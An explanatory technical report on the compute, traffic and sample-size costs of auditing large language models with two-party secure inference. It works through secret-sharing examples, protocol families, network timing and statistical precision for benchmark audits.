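# What it costs to audit a billion-parameter language model under two-party secure inference

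## How two-party secure inference works and where its cost arises

Two-party secure inference is a cryptographic technique that runs one party's machine-learning model on another party's input without either seeing the other's data. Both learn only an output they agreed on beforehand, such as a score. The theory dates from the 1980s, but its use on large language models is recent. The obstacle is that a prediction that takes an ordinary graphics processor a fraction of a second can take two machines many seconds or minutes and require them to exchange gigabytes of messages.

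An auditor wants to test a model on items its developer has never seen, because a developer who has seen them can train on them. The developer refuses to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because whoever holds them can copy the model. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, call the solution private benchmarking. A model M with weights w receives item xᵢ, and the protocol outputs a bit zᵢ that equals 1 when M(w, xᵢ) matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is the average of these bits. The auditor knows the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) but not its weights. Giving the model and the items to a trusted third party, or running the test inside a processor that locks out its own operator, would take much less computation and communication. Cryptography is for cases where the parties will accept neither.

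Most published protocols assume that both parties are semi-honest. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition: a semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. The protocol is private if an efficient program, given only what that party is allowed to know, could produce messages that nobody can tell from the real ones. The definition does not limit what the agreed output reveals. It also does not cover malicious parties, which may deviate from the protocol, and protecting against them adds overhead.

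### What the model has to compute

A language model reads text as tokens, numbered fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all such models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, multiplies the token vectors by weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in a query vector. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. The second part, the feed-forward network, multiplies by a weight matrix, applies a smooth function such as GeLU or SiLU to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix.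 Normalisation steps around both parts rescale the vectors.

A forward pass is one run of the model that predicts the next token. The first pass processes the whole prompt at once, and an audit that needs only a multiple-choice letter can stop there. A written answer takes one more pass for every further token. In these later passes, the model reuses the cached keys and values of all past tokens and computes a query only for the newest one. The cache makes attention work per pass grow linearly with the length of the text so far, rather than quadratically.

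Under secure inference the cache must stay hidden too, since it mixes the auditor's text with the developer's weights. *MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses protocols that split the cache into two random-looking secret shares, one stored by each party. *CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cache as ciphertexts, which the two parties must refresh from time to time. *CryptoGen* also points out that several well-known earlier systems have no reusable cache and produce only one next token. A planner cannot multiply such a system's per-token figure at a short prompt by the length of an answer, because the model would have to process the whole growing text again for every new token.

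### Adding and multiplying with secret shares

A secret share is one of two random-looking numbers that add up to a hidden value. Real systems do this arithmetic on 64-bit integers and drop any overflow. For simplicity, the examples below use two decimal digits, so every number wraps around at 100.

Suppose the auditor holds the value 7 and the developer holds the weight 5. The auditor draws a random number, 49, sends it to the developer and keeps 58, because 58 + 49 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The developer draws 21, sends it to the auditor and keeps 84, because 21 + 84 = 105, which is 5 modulo 100. The developer now holds 49 and 84, and the 49 is compatible with every value the auditor could have had.

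The two parties can add secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages. The auditor adds its shares, 58 + 21 = 79, and the developer adds its shares, 49 + 84 = 133, which wraps to 33 modulo 100. Combining the results gives 79 + 33 = 112, which wraps to 12, the correct sum.

Multiplication requires a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c. The parties hold shares of all three numbers before the computation starts, but neither party knows the numbers themselves. For example, if a = 13 and b = 29, then c = 377, which wraps to 77.

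| | Auditor's share | Developer's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| y | 21 | 84 | 5 |
| a | 40 | 73 | 13 |
| b | 66 | 63 | 29 |
| c | 15 | 62 | 77 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends both results across. Both now learn x − a = 94 and y − b = 76. These two numbers give nothing away, since a and b are random and secret. The product follows from the identity

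xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b).

The auditor computes 15 + 94·66 + 76·40 + 94·76 = 16,403, which wraps to 3. Only one party may add the last term, so the developer leaves it out and computes 62 + 94·63 + 76·73 = 11,532, which wraps to 32. Their shares add up to 35.

With 64-bit numbers, this multiplication requires one round and 32 bytes of traffic, counting both directions. A round is an exchange in which the parties must wait for each other, and it takes at least one trip across the network and back. The triple belongs to the offline phase, the work the parties can finish before they know the test item. The online phase is all the work that needs the item. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication, because if a hid two different values, the difference between the two published numbers would equal the difference between the secrets.

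### Why matrix products need encryption or prepared randomness

A transformer consists mostly of matrix products. Multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix (a 128-token prompt in a small model) by a 768 × 768 weight matrix takes about 75 million ordinary multiplications. At 32 bytes each, that would be 2.4 GB of online traffic for one product. If the parties instead use a triple made of whole matrices, they mask each matrix entry only once, and the online traffic falls to about 11 MB. But to make that triple without outside help, the two parties must compute another secret matrix product.

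The parties can multiply shared numbers using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertexts without decrypting them. The product of two shared numbers is (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁), where the auditor holds x₀ and y₀ and the developer holds x₁ and y₁. The auditor can compute x₀y₀ alone, and the developer can do the same for x₁y₁. For a mixed term such as x₀y₁, the auditor encrypts x₀ and sends it to the developer. The developer multiplies the ciphertext by y₁, subtracts a random number and returns the result for the auditor to decrypt. The decrypted result and the random number are then shares of x₀y₁. Multiplying by the developer's own weights takes one such exchange, while multiplying queries by keys inside attention takes two because both sides hold only shares.

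Homomorphic encryption greatly reduces traffic. For the 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product, Lu and colleagues measured 18.41 GB with oblivious transfer, an older tool in which a receiver picks one of a sender's messages and the sender does not learn which. Their homomorphic method used 5.02 MB. However, it requires computation on large ciphertexts, and matrix products still take 70 to 95% of the running time in their breakdowns of whole models.

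Secure inference even turns table lookups, which normally need no arithmetic, into matrix products. An ordinary program fetches a token's vector by reading one row of a table. Reading one row would reveal the token, so the parties multiply the entire table by a vector with a 1 in the token's position and 0s elsewhere. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the table has 50,257 rows.

### Why softmax, GeLU and normalisation cause so much traffic

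The remaining steps depend on a number's size, which neither party can tell from its own share. In the two-digit example, 0 to 49 stand for nonnegative numbers and 50 to 99 for negative ones. The auditor holds 58 and the developer 49, and neither can tell whether the hidden value is negative, because that depends on whether the two shares wrap round when added. Lu and colleagues reduce finding the sign of a 64-bit value to checking whether the lower 63 bits of the two shares wrap round when added. The parties do this check with oblivious transfers on pieces of those bits, which takes far more communication than one multiplication.

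Each GeLU requires several comparisons. Lu and colleagues approximate the curve with four pieces: roughly zero below −5, a cubic polynomial up to −1.97, a sixth-degree polynomial up to 3, and the input itself above that. An ordinary program would evaluate only the piece that applies. Here the choice of piece would leak information about the value, so the parties make all three comparisons, evaluate both polynomials, and secretly select the result. They do this for every entry of every feed-forward layer. Lu and colleagues measured 0.40 GB for about a million GeLUs, or some 400 bytes each, and count 3.9 million GeLUs in a single GPT-2 inference, so this function alone takes roughly 1.6 GB.

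Softmax takes more steps. For numerical stability, the parties first find the largest score in each row by comparing scores in pairs, then comparing the larger ones in pairs, until one remains. A row of 128 scores takes seven levels of comparison and a row of 2,000 takes eleven, each with at least one round. The parties then subtract the maximum, compute exponentials, and divide by their sum. Lu and colleagues approximate the exponential as (1 + x/64)⁶⁴, which takes six successive squarings. Normalisation needs a reciprocal square root, which the parties also have to approximate. Fixed-point numbers add work throughout. Each real number enters the protocol multiplied by 2¹⁸, so each product has a factor of 2³⁶, and the parties run another small protocol to scale it back to 2¹⁸.

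Researchers disagree about how much of the delay and traffic in secure inference to attribute to softmax. Zeng and colleagues profiled GPT-2 on 512 tokens and found that attention dominates both, and that softmax accounts for most of attention's share. Lu and colleagues suspect that such findings come largely from a coding mistake, in which a program copies the sum across the row and divides every entry by it instead of computing one reciprocal and multiplying. They found that pattern in the softmax of SPU, part of the SecretFlow software that Zeng and colleagues also used, so some of the measured delay and traffic may be avoidable. The growth with length is unavoidable because every new token needs a softmax over all the tokens before it, in every attention head of every layer.

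### Three families of protocol

The published systems differ mainly in who supplies the randomness and who does the heavy work.

In the first family, which includes BumbleBee and CryptoGen, the two parties work without a third party. They use homomorphic encryption for matrix products and interactive protocols for comparisons, switching between these methods several times in every layer. The reported figures normally include all traffic, including that from preparation, because the two parties do the preparation themselves.

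The second family adds a dealer, a third party that prepares random keys and distributes them before the computation. The dealer chose a and b, so it can multiply them directly, which makes triples easy to produce. *SIGMA* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using function secret sharing, which splits a function, such as a comparison, into two keys. The parties reveal the input under a random mask, each evaluates its own key locally, and the two results add up to the true answer. This reduces long exchanges to very few rounds. But the keys are large, the parties can use them only once, and papers don't always count the traffic needed to deliver them. The dealer must also not collude with either party. In the example above, the dealer would know that a = 13 and both parties saw 94, so a dealer who colluded with the developer could add the two to get 107, which is the auditor's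 7 modulo 100.

In the third family, the auditor encrypts the prompt and sends it, the developer runs the entire model on ciphertexts with its own weights unencrypted, and the auditor decrypts the result. *Cachemir* (2026) uses this method with a cache of past tokens. The method needs almost no rounds of communication, but the developer must do a huge amount of computation. This encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so the developer must replace softmax and GeLU with polynomials. Each operation also adds noise to the ciphertext, so the developer must regularly run a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping to reduce the noise before it corrupts the content.

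### From rounds and traffic to time

For all three families the elapsed time is approximately

**time = rounds × round-trip time + traffic ÷ bandwidth + local computation**

The formula assumes that the machines sit idle while messages travel, so a program that computes and communicates at the same time will finish somewhat sooner than it predicts. Traffic is the number of bytes that cross the link, including any offline keys that must be sent in the same period. Bandwidth must also be in bytes, so a link of 5 gigabits per second counts as 0.625 gigabytes per second.

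Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, provide the numbers to try it on. They ran BERT-Base, a text model with 110 million weights, on one 128-token input, using a protocol that relies on shares and bitwise comparisons. With a link of 50 gigabytes per second and a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds, as inside one building, the online phase takes 5.2 seconds. With the same bandwidth and a round trip of 70 milliseconds it takes 182. Dividing the difference by the extra delay gives about 2,525 rounds. Their results at lower bandwidths imply a little over 3 GB of traffic, and about 5 seconds remain for computation. Three constants (2,525 rounds, 3.3 GB and 5.1 seconds) then come close to all five of their networks:

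| Round trip | Bandwidth | Rounds | Traffic | Computation | Sum | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 0.05 s | 0.07 s | 5.1 s | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 0.05 s | 3.3 s | 5.1 s | 8.5 s | 8.2 s |
| 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 177 s | 0.07 s | 5.1 s | 182 s | 182 s |
| 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 177 s | 3.3 s | 5.1 s | 185 s | 186 s |
| 70 ms | 0.07 GB/s | 177 s | 47 s | 5.1 s | 229 s | 232 s |

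The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one machine and estimated network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. The table therefore mostly reflects how they made that estimate. A real link, with congestion and protocol overhead, could be slower.

The table shows how two papers can accurately report times for the same protocol that differ by a factor of 35. For a single short input on a long-distance link, nearly all the time is network latency, and fifty times the bandwidth cuts only four seconds from 186. Bandwidth matters more as the model and the number of simultaneous inputs grow, because traffic grows with them while many inputs can share the same rounds. *Comet* (2025) reports that communication takes over 90% of the time for a seven-billion-weight model on a 5-gigabit link.

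An audit plan therefore has to specify the network link between the two machines. *LRD-MPC* (2026) treats a bandwidth of 5 gigabits per second and a latency of 35 milliseconds as typical between servers in the north and south of the United States. If the 35 milliseconds are a full round trip, the BERT-Base protocol would take about 99 seconds, with about 88 for communication rounds, 5 for sending data and 5 for computation. Putting both machines in one data centre would cut the total to under 11 seconds at the same bandwidth. However, Huang and colleagues doubt that parties who must not collude can credibly share a site, and they treat the long-distance link as the normal case.

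Which protocol family is faster depends on the network. Huang and colleagues estimate that running BERT-Base on encrypted prompts takes 149 seconds on any network. That is almost thirty times as long as the share-based protocol takes within one building, but less time than it takes over a connection with 70 milliseconds of latency.

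## How many items and tokens an audit needs

The time formula covers one run of the model. An audit's total time is the time for one run multiplied by the number of runs, which depends on how the auditor scores each item and how many items the test contains. Scoring an item takes between one forward pass and tens of thousands, depending on the method, so these choices can affect the total time more than the choice of protocol.

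### Forward passes per item

A multiple-choice question can be scored in one pass. The prompt ends where the answer letter belongs, and the parties compare the model's highest-scoring next token with the correct letter while both stay hidden. One pass can also check a longer answer if the auditor knows it, because the model predicts the next token at every position. The auditor appends the right answer to the prompt and checks whether the model would have produced each of its tokens. Rajore and colleagues used LAMBADA, which suits this method because the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Their version has 5,153 items.

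When the options are phrases instead of letters, the auditor can append each option in turn and pick the one the model assigns the highest probability. This takes one pass per option. MMLU-Pro, a test of graduate-level knowledge, has 12,000 questions with ten options each, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. Scoring it this way would take 120,000 passes. A protocol with a reusable cache saves much of this work by processing the question only once. For a 100-token question with four 10-token options, it processes 140 tokens instead of 440.

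A written answer of 256 tokens takes 256 passes, which must run one after another because each needs the token before it. Chains of reasoning also take one pass per token, but they are much longer. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 21 tokens per answer on addition problems at its minimal reasoning setting and 3,779 on the same problems at its maximal one. On exponentials, the averages were 21 and 28,086.

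Agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and reads the results over many steps, are longer still. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) logs sessions in which models worked on questions about images and videos. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.8 million to 24 million input tokens and 40,000 to 156,000 output tokens per session, depending on the dataset. The input counts include tokens re-read from the model's cache, which a secure protocol with a cache would not have to process again. Agent tasks also reveal more than a score, because whoever runs a tool sees the command the model sent to it.

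### Items needed for a given precision

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from all the questions the auditor could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on that draw and the score on all of them. For pass/fail items it is

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

where p is the accuracy and n the number of independent items. About 95% of the time the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. For a model that gets 70% right:

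| Items | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.24 points | ± 6.4 |
| 400 | 2.29 points | ± 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | ± 2.8 |
| 5,153 | 0.64 points | ± 1.3 |

Halving the error takes four times as many items, and so roughly four times the money.

The formula gives too few items when they come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic models on DROP was 3.05 times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The extra questions add little cost in ordinary inference, but under secure inference the auditor would pay for about nine questions to get the information of one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)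 reports Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Reaching the evaluations' stated precision would take 2.8 to 6.3 times as many items.

Most audits have to decide something, such as whether a model clears a pass mark or beats a rival. Miller's formula for two models that answer the same items is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. For a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from item to item, σ² is the noise from sampling a model's answer at random, and K is the number of answers sampled per item. Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and the sampling noise to zero, and gets 969 items for a difference of three percentage points. He derives the 1/9 from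 a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, which reduces the number of items to 727. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions still holds after this correction.

The auditor can remove the sampling noise by scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct token, instead of by one sampled answer. In Miller's example, where σ² is 1/6 for each model, using one sampled answer raises the number of items needed from 969 to about 3,900. Under secure inference, a probability reveals more about the weights than a pass/fail bit does. The parties can limit this leakage by adding up the probabilities as secret shares, which requires no messages between them, and revealing only the total. They would also need the total of the squares to compute a standard error.

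For long answers there is no such shortcut, and the auditor has to choose between more questions and more answers per question. If difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Both roughly double the cost, so adding questions is better as long as the auditor can afford to write them.

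Plain pass/fail scores near 70% give the following counts, with the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection as before:

| Difference to detect | One model against a fixed pass mark, or two models on the same items (correlation 0.5) | Two separate sets of items, size of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 165 | 330 |
| 5 points | 660 | 1,320 |
| 3 points | 1,830 | 3,660 |
| 1 point | 16,500 | 33,000 |

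To compare two models item by item, the auditor needs the protocol to reveal each item's result. If the developer agrees to release only the average, the auditor has to plan the audit using the figures in the right-hand column.

### Measuring each subgroup

A fairness audit tests whether a model does worse for some groups of people than for others, so it needs enough items for each group. Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual knowledge test, has about 400 items per language and roughly 6,000 in all, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With 400 separate items in each of two languages, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point gap takes 1,320 items per group, or 13,200 for ten groups.

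Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent comparisons at a 5% error rate will flag at least one nonexistent gap 40% of the time. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per comparison reduces that to about 5% but takes about 70% more items.

Matched items reduce the number of runs an audit needs. The auditor writes each question in two versions that differ only in the detail being tested, such as a name or the language, and compares the answers. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, 660 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap, which takes half as many runs as unmatched items. Some existing tests already allow this, such as MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in many languages.

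### Estimating the score from a chosen subset

Several research groups have tried to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it. Most use item response theory, a method from educational testing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a version in which the probability that a model passes an item is σ(α·θ − β). Here θ stands for the model's abilities, β for the item's difficulty, and α for how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, while σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit these values to past results and pick the most useful items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes an estimator that then computes a full score from the model's real answers on the subset and the predicted probabilities for the remaining items.

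The error depends heavily on that last step. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared plain accuracy on selected items with accuracy on the full set. The average error was 8.6 points on MGSM for one version of the method, and 11.7 points on MMLU, an older knowledge test, for another. On MMLU the subset overstated the score by about 8 points. A random draw of 100 items from a large test would have an average error of about 3.7 points at 70% accuracy. The selected items do worse because the method picks those that best separate models, and these don't represent the whole test.

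Subsets are more useful for ranking models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested how well 50 to 1,000 selected items recover the ranking from a full benchmark, and suggests that 100 to 1,000 is the practical range. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that subsets chosen from one set of questions predicted comparisons on new questions almost as well as on the old ones, but in every case they could reliably detect only large differences between models.

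An audit's items are also secret, so they have no past results. The amount of data needed can be large. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that metabench, one of the better-known methods, drew on more than 5,000 model records. The auditor can collect such data privately by running the secret items on open-weight models, on its own machines and at ordinary speed.

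But the prediction assumes that the same items are hard for the hidden model as for the open ones. That assumption is wrong if the developer trained the model on leaked questions or tuned it to fail certain ones, which audits are meant to detect. The saving is therefore most reliable when an auditor tracks successive versions of a model it has already measured in full. For a first audit, a random subset is safer. Cutting 5,153 items to 1,000 at random saves four-fifths of the cost and raises the standard error from 0.64 to 1.45 points, whatever the model is like.

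### How long the answers are

The number of tokens per item varies even more than the number of items. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives average answer lengths for several commercial models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues collected the token budgets that published evaluations typically allow for one attempt at a task.

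| Benchmark | Content | Tokens per item | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge | 215–681 | average generated, GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 1,162–1,714 | same |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | typical budget |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | typical budget |
| FrontierMath | research-level mathematics | 1 million | typical budget |
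| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 0.5–16 million | typical budget |

The averages in the first two rows are probably lower than they would be if the models reasoned freely. In the same tests, these models solved only 10 to 43% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, which suggests that the set-up kept their reasoning short.

Limiting the number of tokens a model can use per question saves money, but on some tests it badly understates the model's ability. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by about 12 points over the typical budget. On HealthBench, a far larger budget added only 0.3 points. An auditor can find out which tests need a large budget by trying open models first.

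*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted reasoning and answer tokens together on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. GPT-5.4 at medium effort averaged 3,177 tokens per problem, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort 13,271, Claude Opus 4.6 28,582, and DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort 83,585. The problems were chosen because models' token counts vary most on them, so typical questions may need fewer tokens. The paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the output of reasoning models grows about fivefold per year. But Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 7,481 tokens, with nearly the same accuracy as 4.6.

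Most secure inference protocols have only been tried on small models, which need less computation per pass but may need many more passes. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights wrote about 115,000 tokens per problem, 4.4 times as many as the version with 397 billion, and got far fewer problems right.

Hiding the length of an answer increases the computation an audit needs. The developer can count the model's forward passes, so an answer that stops early reveals something about the question. To prevent this, the parties can run every answer to the same length and ignore whatever comes after its end. Every answer then takes as much computation as the longest one they allow, which may be much longer than a typical answer. Du and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote far more on some mathematics problems than on most.

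### Three reference workloads

Three workloads range from the cheapest audit to one that lets a model reason at length. The one-pass audit follows the LAMBADA test of Rajore and colleagues, with every prompt padded to 128 tokens. The written-answer audit has 1,000 items, the minimum Miller recommends. The long-reasoning audit has 200 items, close to the 198 in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Each answer in this audit has 20,000 tokens, in the middle of the range in *OckBench*.

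| | One-pass audit | Written-answer audit | Long-reasoning audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,153 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Prompt tokens per item | 128 | 512 | 2,000 |
| Generated tokens per item | none | 256 | 20,000 |
| Total prompt tokens | 659,584 | 512,000 | 400,000 |
| Total generated tokens | none | 256,000 | 4,000,000 |
| **Total tokens** | **659,584** | **768,000** | **4,400,000** |
| Forward passes | 5,153 | 256,000 | 4,000,000 |
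| Longest run of consecutive passes | 1 | 256 | 20,000 |
| Token pairs in attention, per head and layer | 43 million | 295 million | 48 billion |
| Standard error at 70% accuracy | 0.64 points | 1.45 points | 3.24 points |

The total number of tokens is a poor guide to cost. The long-reasoning audit has about seven times as many tokens as the one-pass audit, but it takes nearly 800 times as many passes and has over 1,000 times as many token pairs, because each new token attends to all the text before it. Yet it is the least precise of the three audits, and can only tell whether a model is above or below a pass mark if the gap is at least about nine points.

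The long-reasoning audit is still small by current standards. GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million tokens, nearly 14 times as many as the audit does, in the test suite behind Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. None of the nine tests that Artificial Analysis lists for version 5.0.1 of its index is multiple-choice, so an auditor could not reproduce that index with single forward passes.

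The one-pass audit is also easier to run in parallel because its items don't depend on each other. The parties can process as many at once as their memory allows, in the same communication rounds. The long-reasoning audit needs 20,000 passes in sequence, no matter how many items run in parallel.

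## Per-token figures for protocols run by the two parties alone

For protocols without a dealer, the most detailed measurement on a model of LLaMA scale comes from BumbleBee, which generated one token with LLaMA-7B in 7.96 minutes using 6.27 GB of traffic. But the prompt had only eight tokens, and audit items are rarely that short.

### Iron, CipherGPT and BOLT

Iron (2022), an early two-party system for transformers, took about 34 minutes and 76.5 GB of communication to run BERT-base on a 128-token input. On BERT-large, which has twice as many layers, it took about 92 minutes and 220 GB. BOLT (2024) cut the BERT-base run to 8.89 minutes and 59.61 GB, and BumbleBee cut it to 2.55 minutes and 6.40 GB. Lu and colleagues, who built BumbleBee, ran BOLT on their own machines but copied Iron's figures from its paper, so the comparison with BOLT is more reliable. Iron and BOLT handled only BERT-type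 models, which classify text rather than generate it.

BumbleBee's lower traffic comes from several design choices. It does both matrix products and comparisons modulo 2⁶⁴, whereas BOLT does matrix products modulo a prime and comparisons modulo a power of two, so the parties must keep converting their shares between the two forms. BumbleBee also replaces many multiplications with squarings, which need half as much communication, and uses a newer form of oblivious transfer that sends less data but needs more local computation.

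CipherGPT (2023) ran GPT2-base, the smallest GPT-2, on 256 tokens with 14 GB of traffic. BumbleBee sends 6.61 GB for 128 tokens on the same model, about the same per prompt token. But CipherGPT's matrix products need little traffic only when the parties pool about ten million rows, so the method suits generating long texts better than single passes.

### How BumbleBee multiplies matrices

BumbleBee encrypts polynomials, and multiplying two polynomials also computes dot products. To multiply the row (1, 2) by the column (9, 11), one party writes its row as 1 + 2X and the other writes its column in reverse order as 11 + 9X. The product is

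(1 + 2X)(11 + 9X) = 11 + 31X + 18X².

The middle coefficient, 31, is the dot product 1·9 + 2·11. The other two coefficients are not used. In a real run, a ciphertext typically holds a polynomial with 8,192 coefficients, and multiplying two such polynomials computes many dot products at once.

The useless coefficients take up space in the ciphertexts that the parties send back. When multiplying a 16 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, the older method sends about 25 MB, and packing the useful coefficients into fewer ciphertexts reduces this to about 2.9 MB. Packing used to be slow. On the 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product, Lu and colleagues measured 0.66 seconds without packing and 7.07 seconds with the earlier packing method.

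Their own method takes 0.51 seconds and sends no more data than the earlier one. The party holding the ciphertext makes a copy of the encrypted polynomial in which every odd-numbered coefficient has the opposite sign, and adds it to the original. The odd coefficients cancel and the even ones double. Similar steps each remove half of the remaining coefficients, and after six steps in total only every 64th is left. The party can then pack 64 of these polynomials into one ciphertext. Multiplying by a constant at the start corrects for the doubling.

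BumbleBee also uses homomorphic encryption to multiply individual numbers, as in normalisation and softmax. About a million such products take 1.71 seconds and 106 MB, or about 106 bytes each, compared with 32 bytes with a ready-made Beaver triple.

### How BumbleBee evaluates SiLU and softmax

LLaMA uses SiLU where GPT-2 uses GeLU. BumbleBee approximates SiLU as roughly zero below −8, one polynomial from −8 to −4, another from −4 to 4, and the input itself above 4. This takes three comparisons per number, as with GeLU.

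Two shortcuts speed up these comparisons. The parties put all three comparisons of a number into one oblivious transfer with a longer message, which cut the time for GeLU by about 35%. They also ignore the lowest bits of the number. This sometimes selects the wrong piece near a threshold, but neighbouring polynomials have nearly the same value there, so the error is small. For softmax, they set the exponential to zero when its input is below −14, where the true value is less than one millionth.

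These approximations slightly change the model that the auditor measures. With BERT-base, accuracy stayed at 70.0% on a 277-item language test and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on a 1,000-item one. With ViT-base, an image classifier, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.6% on 1,000 images. A drop of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard error in the one-pass audit, so it could matter in a close decision. The accuracy tests covered only these two models, so an auditor of a LLaMA-type model should first measure the effect on an open model of the same architecture.

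### The LLaMA-7B run

Lu and colleagues used two rented Alibaba Cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors (vCPUs) and 256 GB of memory. The link between them had a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip time of 0.5 milliseconds. The reported time covers everything except loading the model from disk, and the traffic figure includes both directions.

| Operation | Time | Traffic |
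|---|---|---|
| Products with the weight matrices | 316 s | 1.20 GB |
| Matrix products between hidden values in attention | 12 s | 0.78 GB |
| Looking up the prompt tokens | 11 s | 0.08 GB |
| SiLU | 17 s | 2.13 GB |
| Multiplications of individual numbers | 17 s | 1.88 GB |
| Exponentials, reciprocals, square roots, comparisons | 12 s | 0.20 GB |
| Not itemised | 92 s | none |
| **Total** | **478 s** | **6.27 GB** |

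The 225 products with weight matrices, seven per layer and one at the end, account for two-thirds of the time but less than a fifth of the data sent. SiLU and the multiplications of individual numbers account for 64% of the data and 7% of the time.

Sending all the data takes at most 54 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, or just over 10% of the run. Faster processors would therefore shorten the run far more than a faster link would. In the BERT-Base example of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, network delay accounted for most of the running time.

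On a moderately slower link, lower bandwidth accounts for most of the added time. Lu and colleagues also tested smaller models at 400 megabits per second with a 4-millisecond round trip. GPT2-base with 64 tokens took 34 seconds longer, and the lower bandwidth alone would add about 36. BERT-large took 217 seconds longer, and bandwidth alone would add 211. BERT-base took 139 seconds longer, but bandwidth explains only 82 of them. Counting only the effect of bandwidth, the LLaMA-7B run would take about 80 seconds longer on this link, or 9.3 minutes in total.

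The number of rounds matters more on a long-distance link. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protocols for nonlinear functions take more than a hundred rounds. If softmax, SiLU and normalisation each take 100 rounds, then 32 layers take 9,600 rounds. With a 70-millisecond round trip, those rounds would add about 11 minutes to every pass, more than doubling BumbleBee's time for LLaMA-7B.

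An earlier version of the BumbleBee paper by Lu and colleagues gave about 14 minutes for one LLaMA-7B token, and the conference version gives about eight, so it is worth checking which version a quoted speed comes from.

### How the cost grows with the prompt

The GPT2-base runs show the effect of doubling the length of the prompt on the same machines and link:

| Prompt | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
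| 64 tokens | 1.48 min | 2.77 GB |
| 128 tokens | 3.06 min | 6.61 GB |

When the length doubles, time rises by a factor of 2.07 and traffic by 2.39. Most operations handle each token once, so their work doubles, but softmax handles every pair of tokens, so its work quadruples. Fitting the two traffic figures as the sum of a part proportional to the length and a part proportional to its square gives a quadratic share of about a third of the 6.61 GB. At 512 tokens, the prompt length in the written-answer audit, the same fit gives about 52 GB, two-thirds of it quadratic. This is a rough estimate, because two measurements cannot confirm the shape of the curve.

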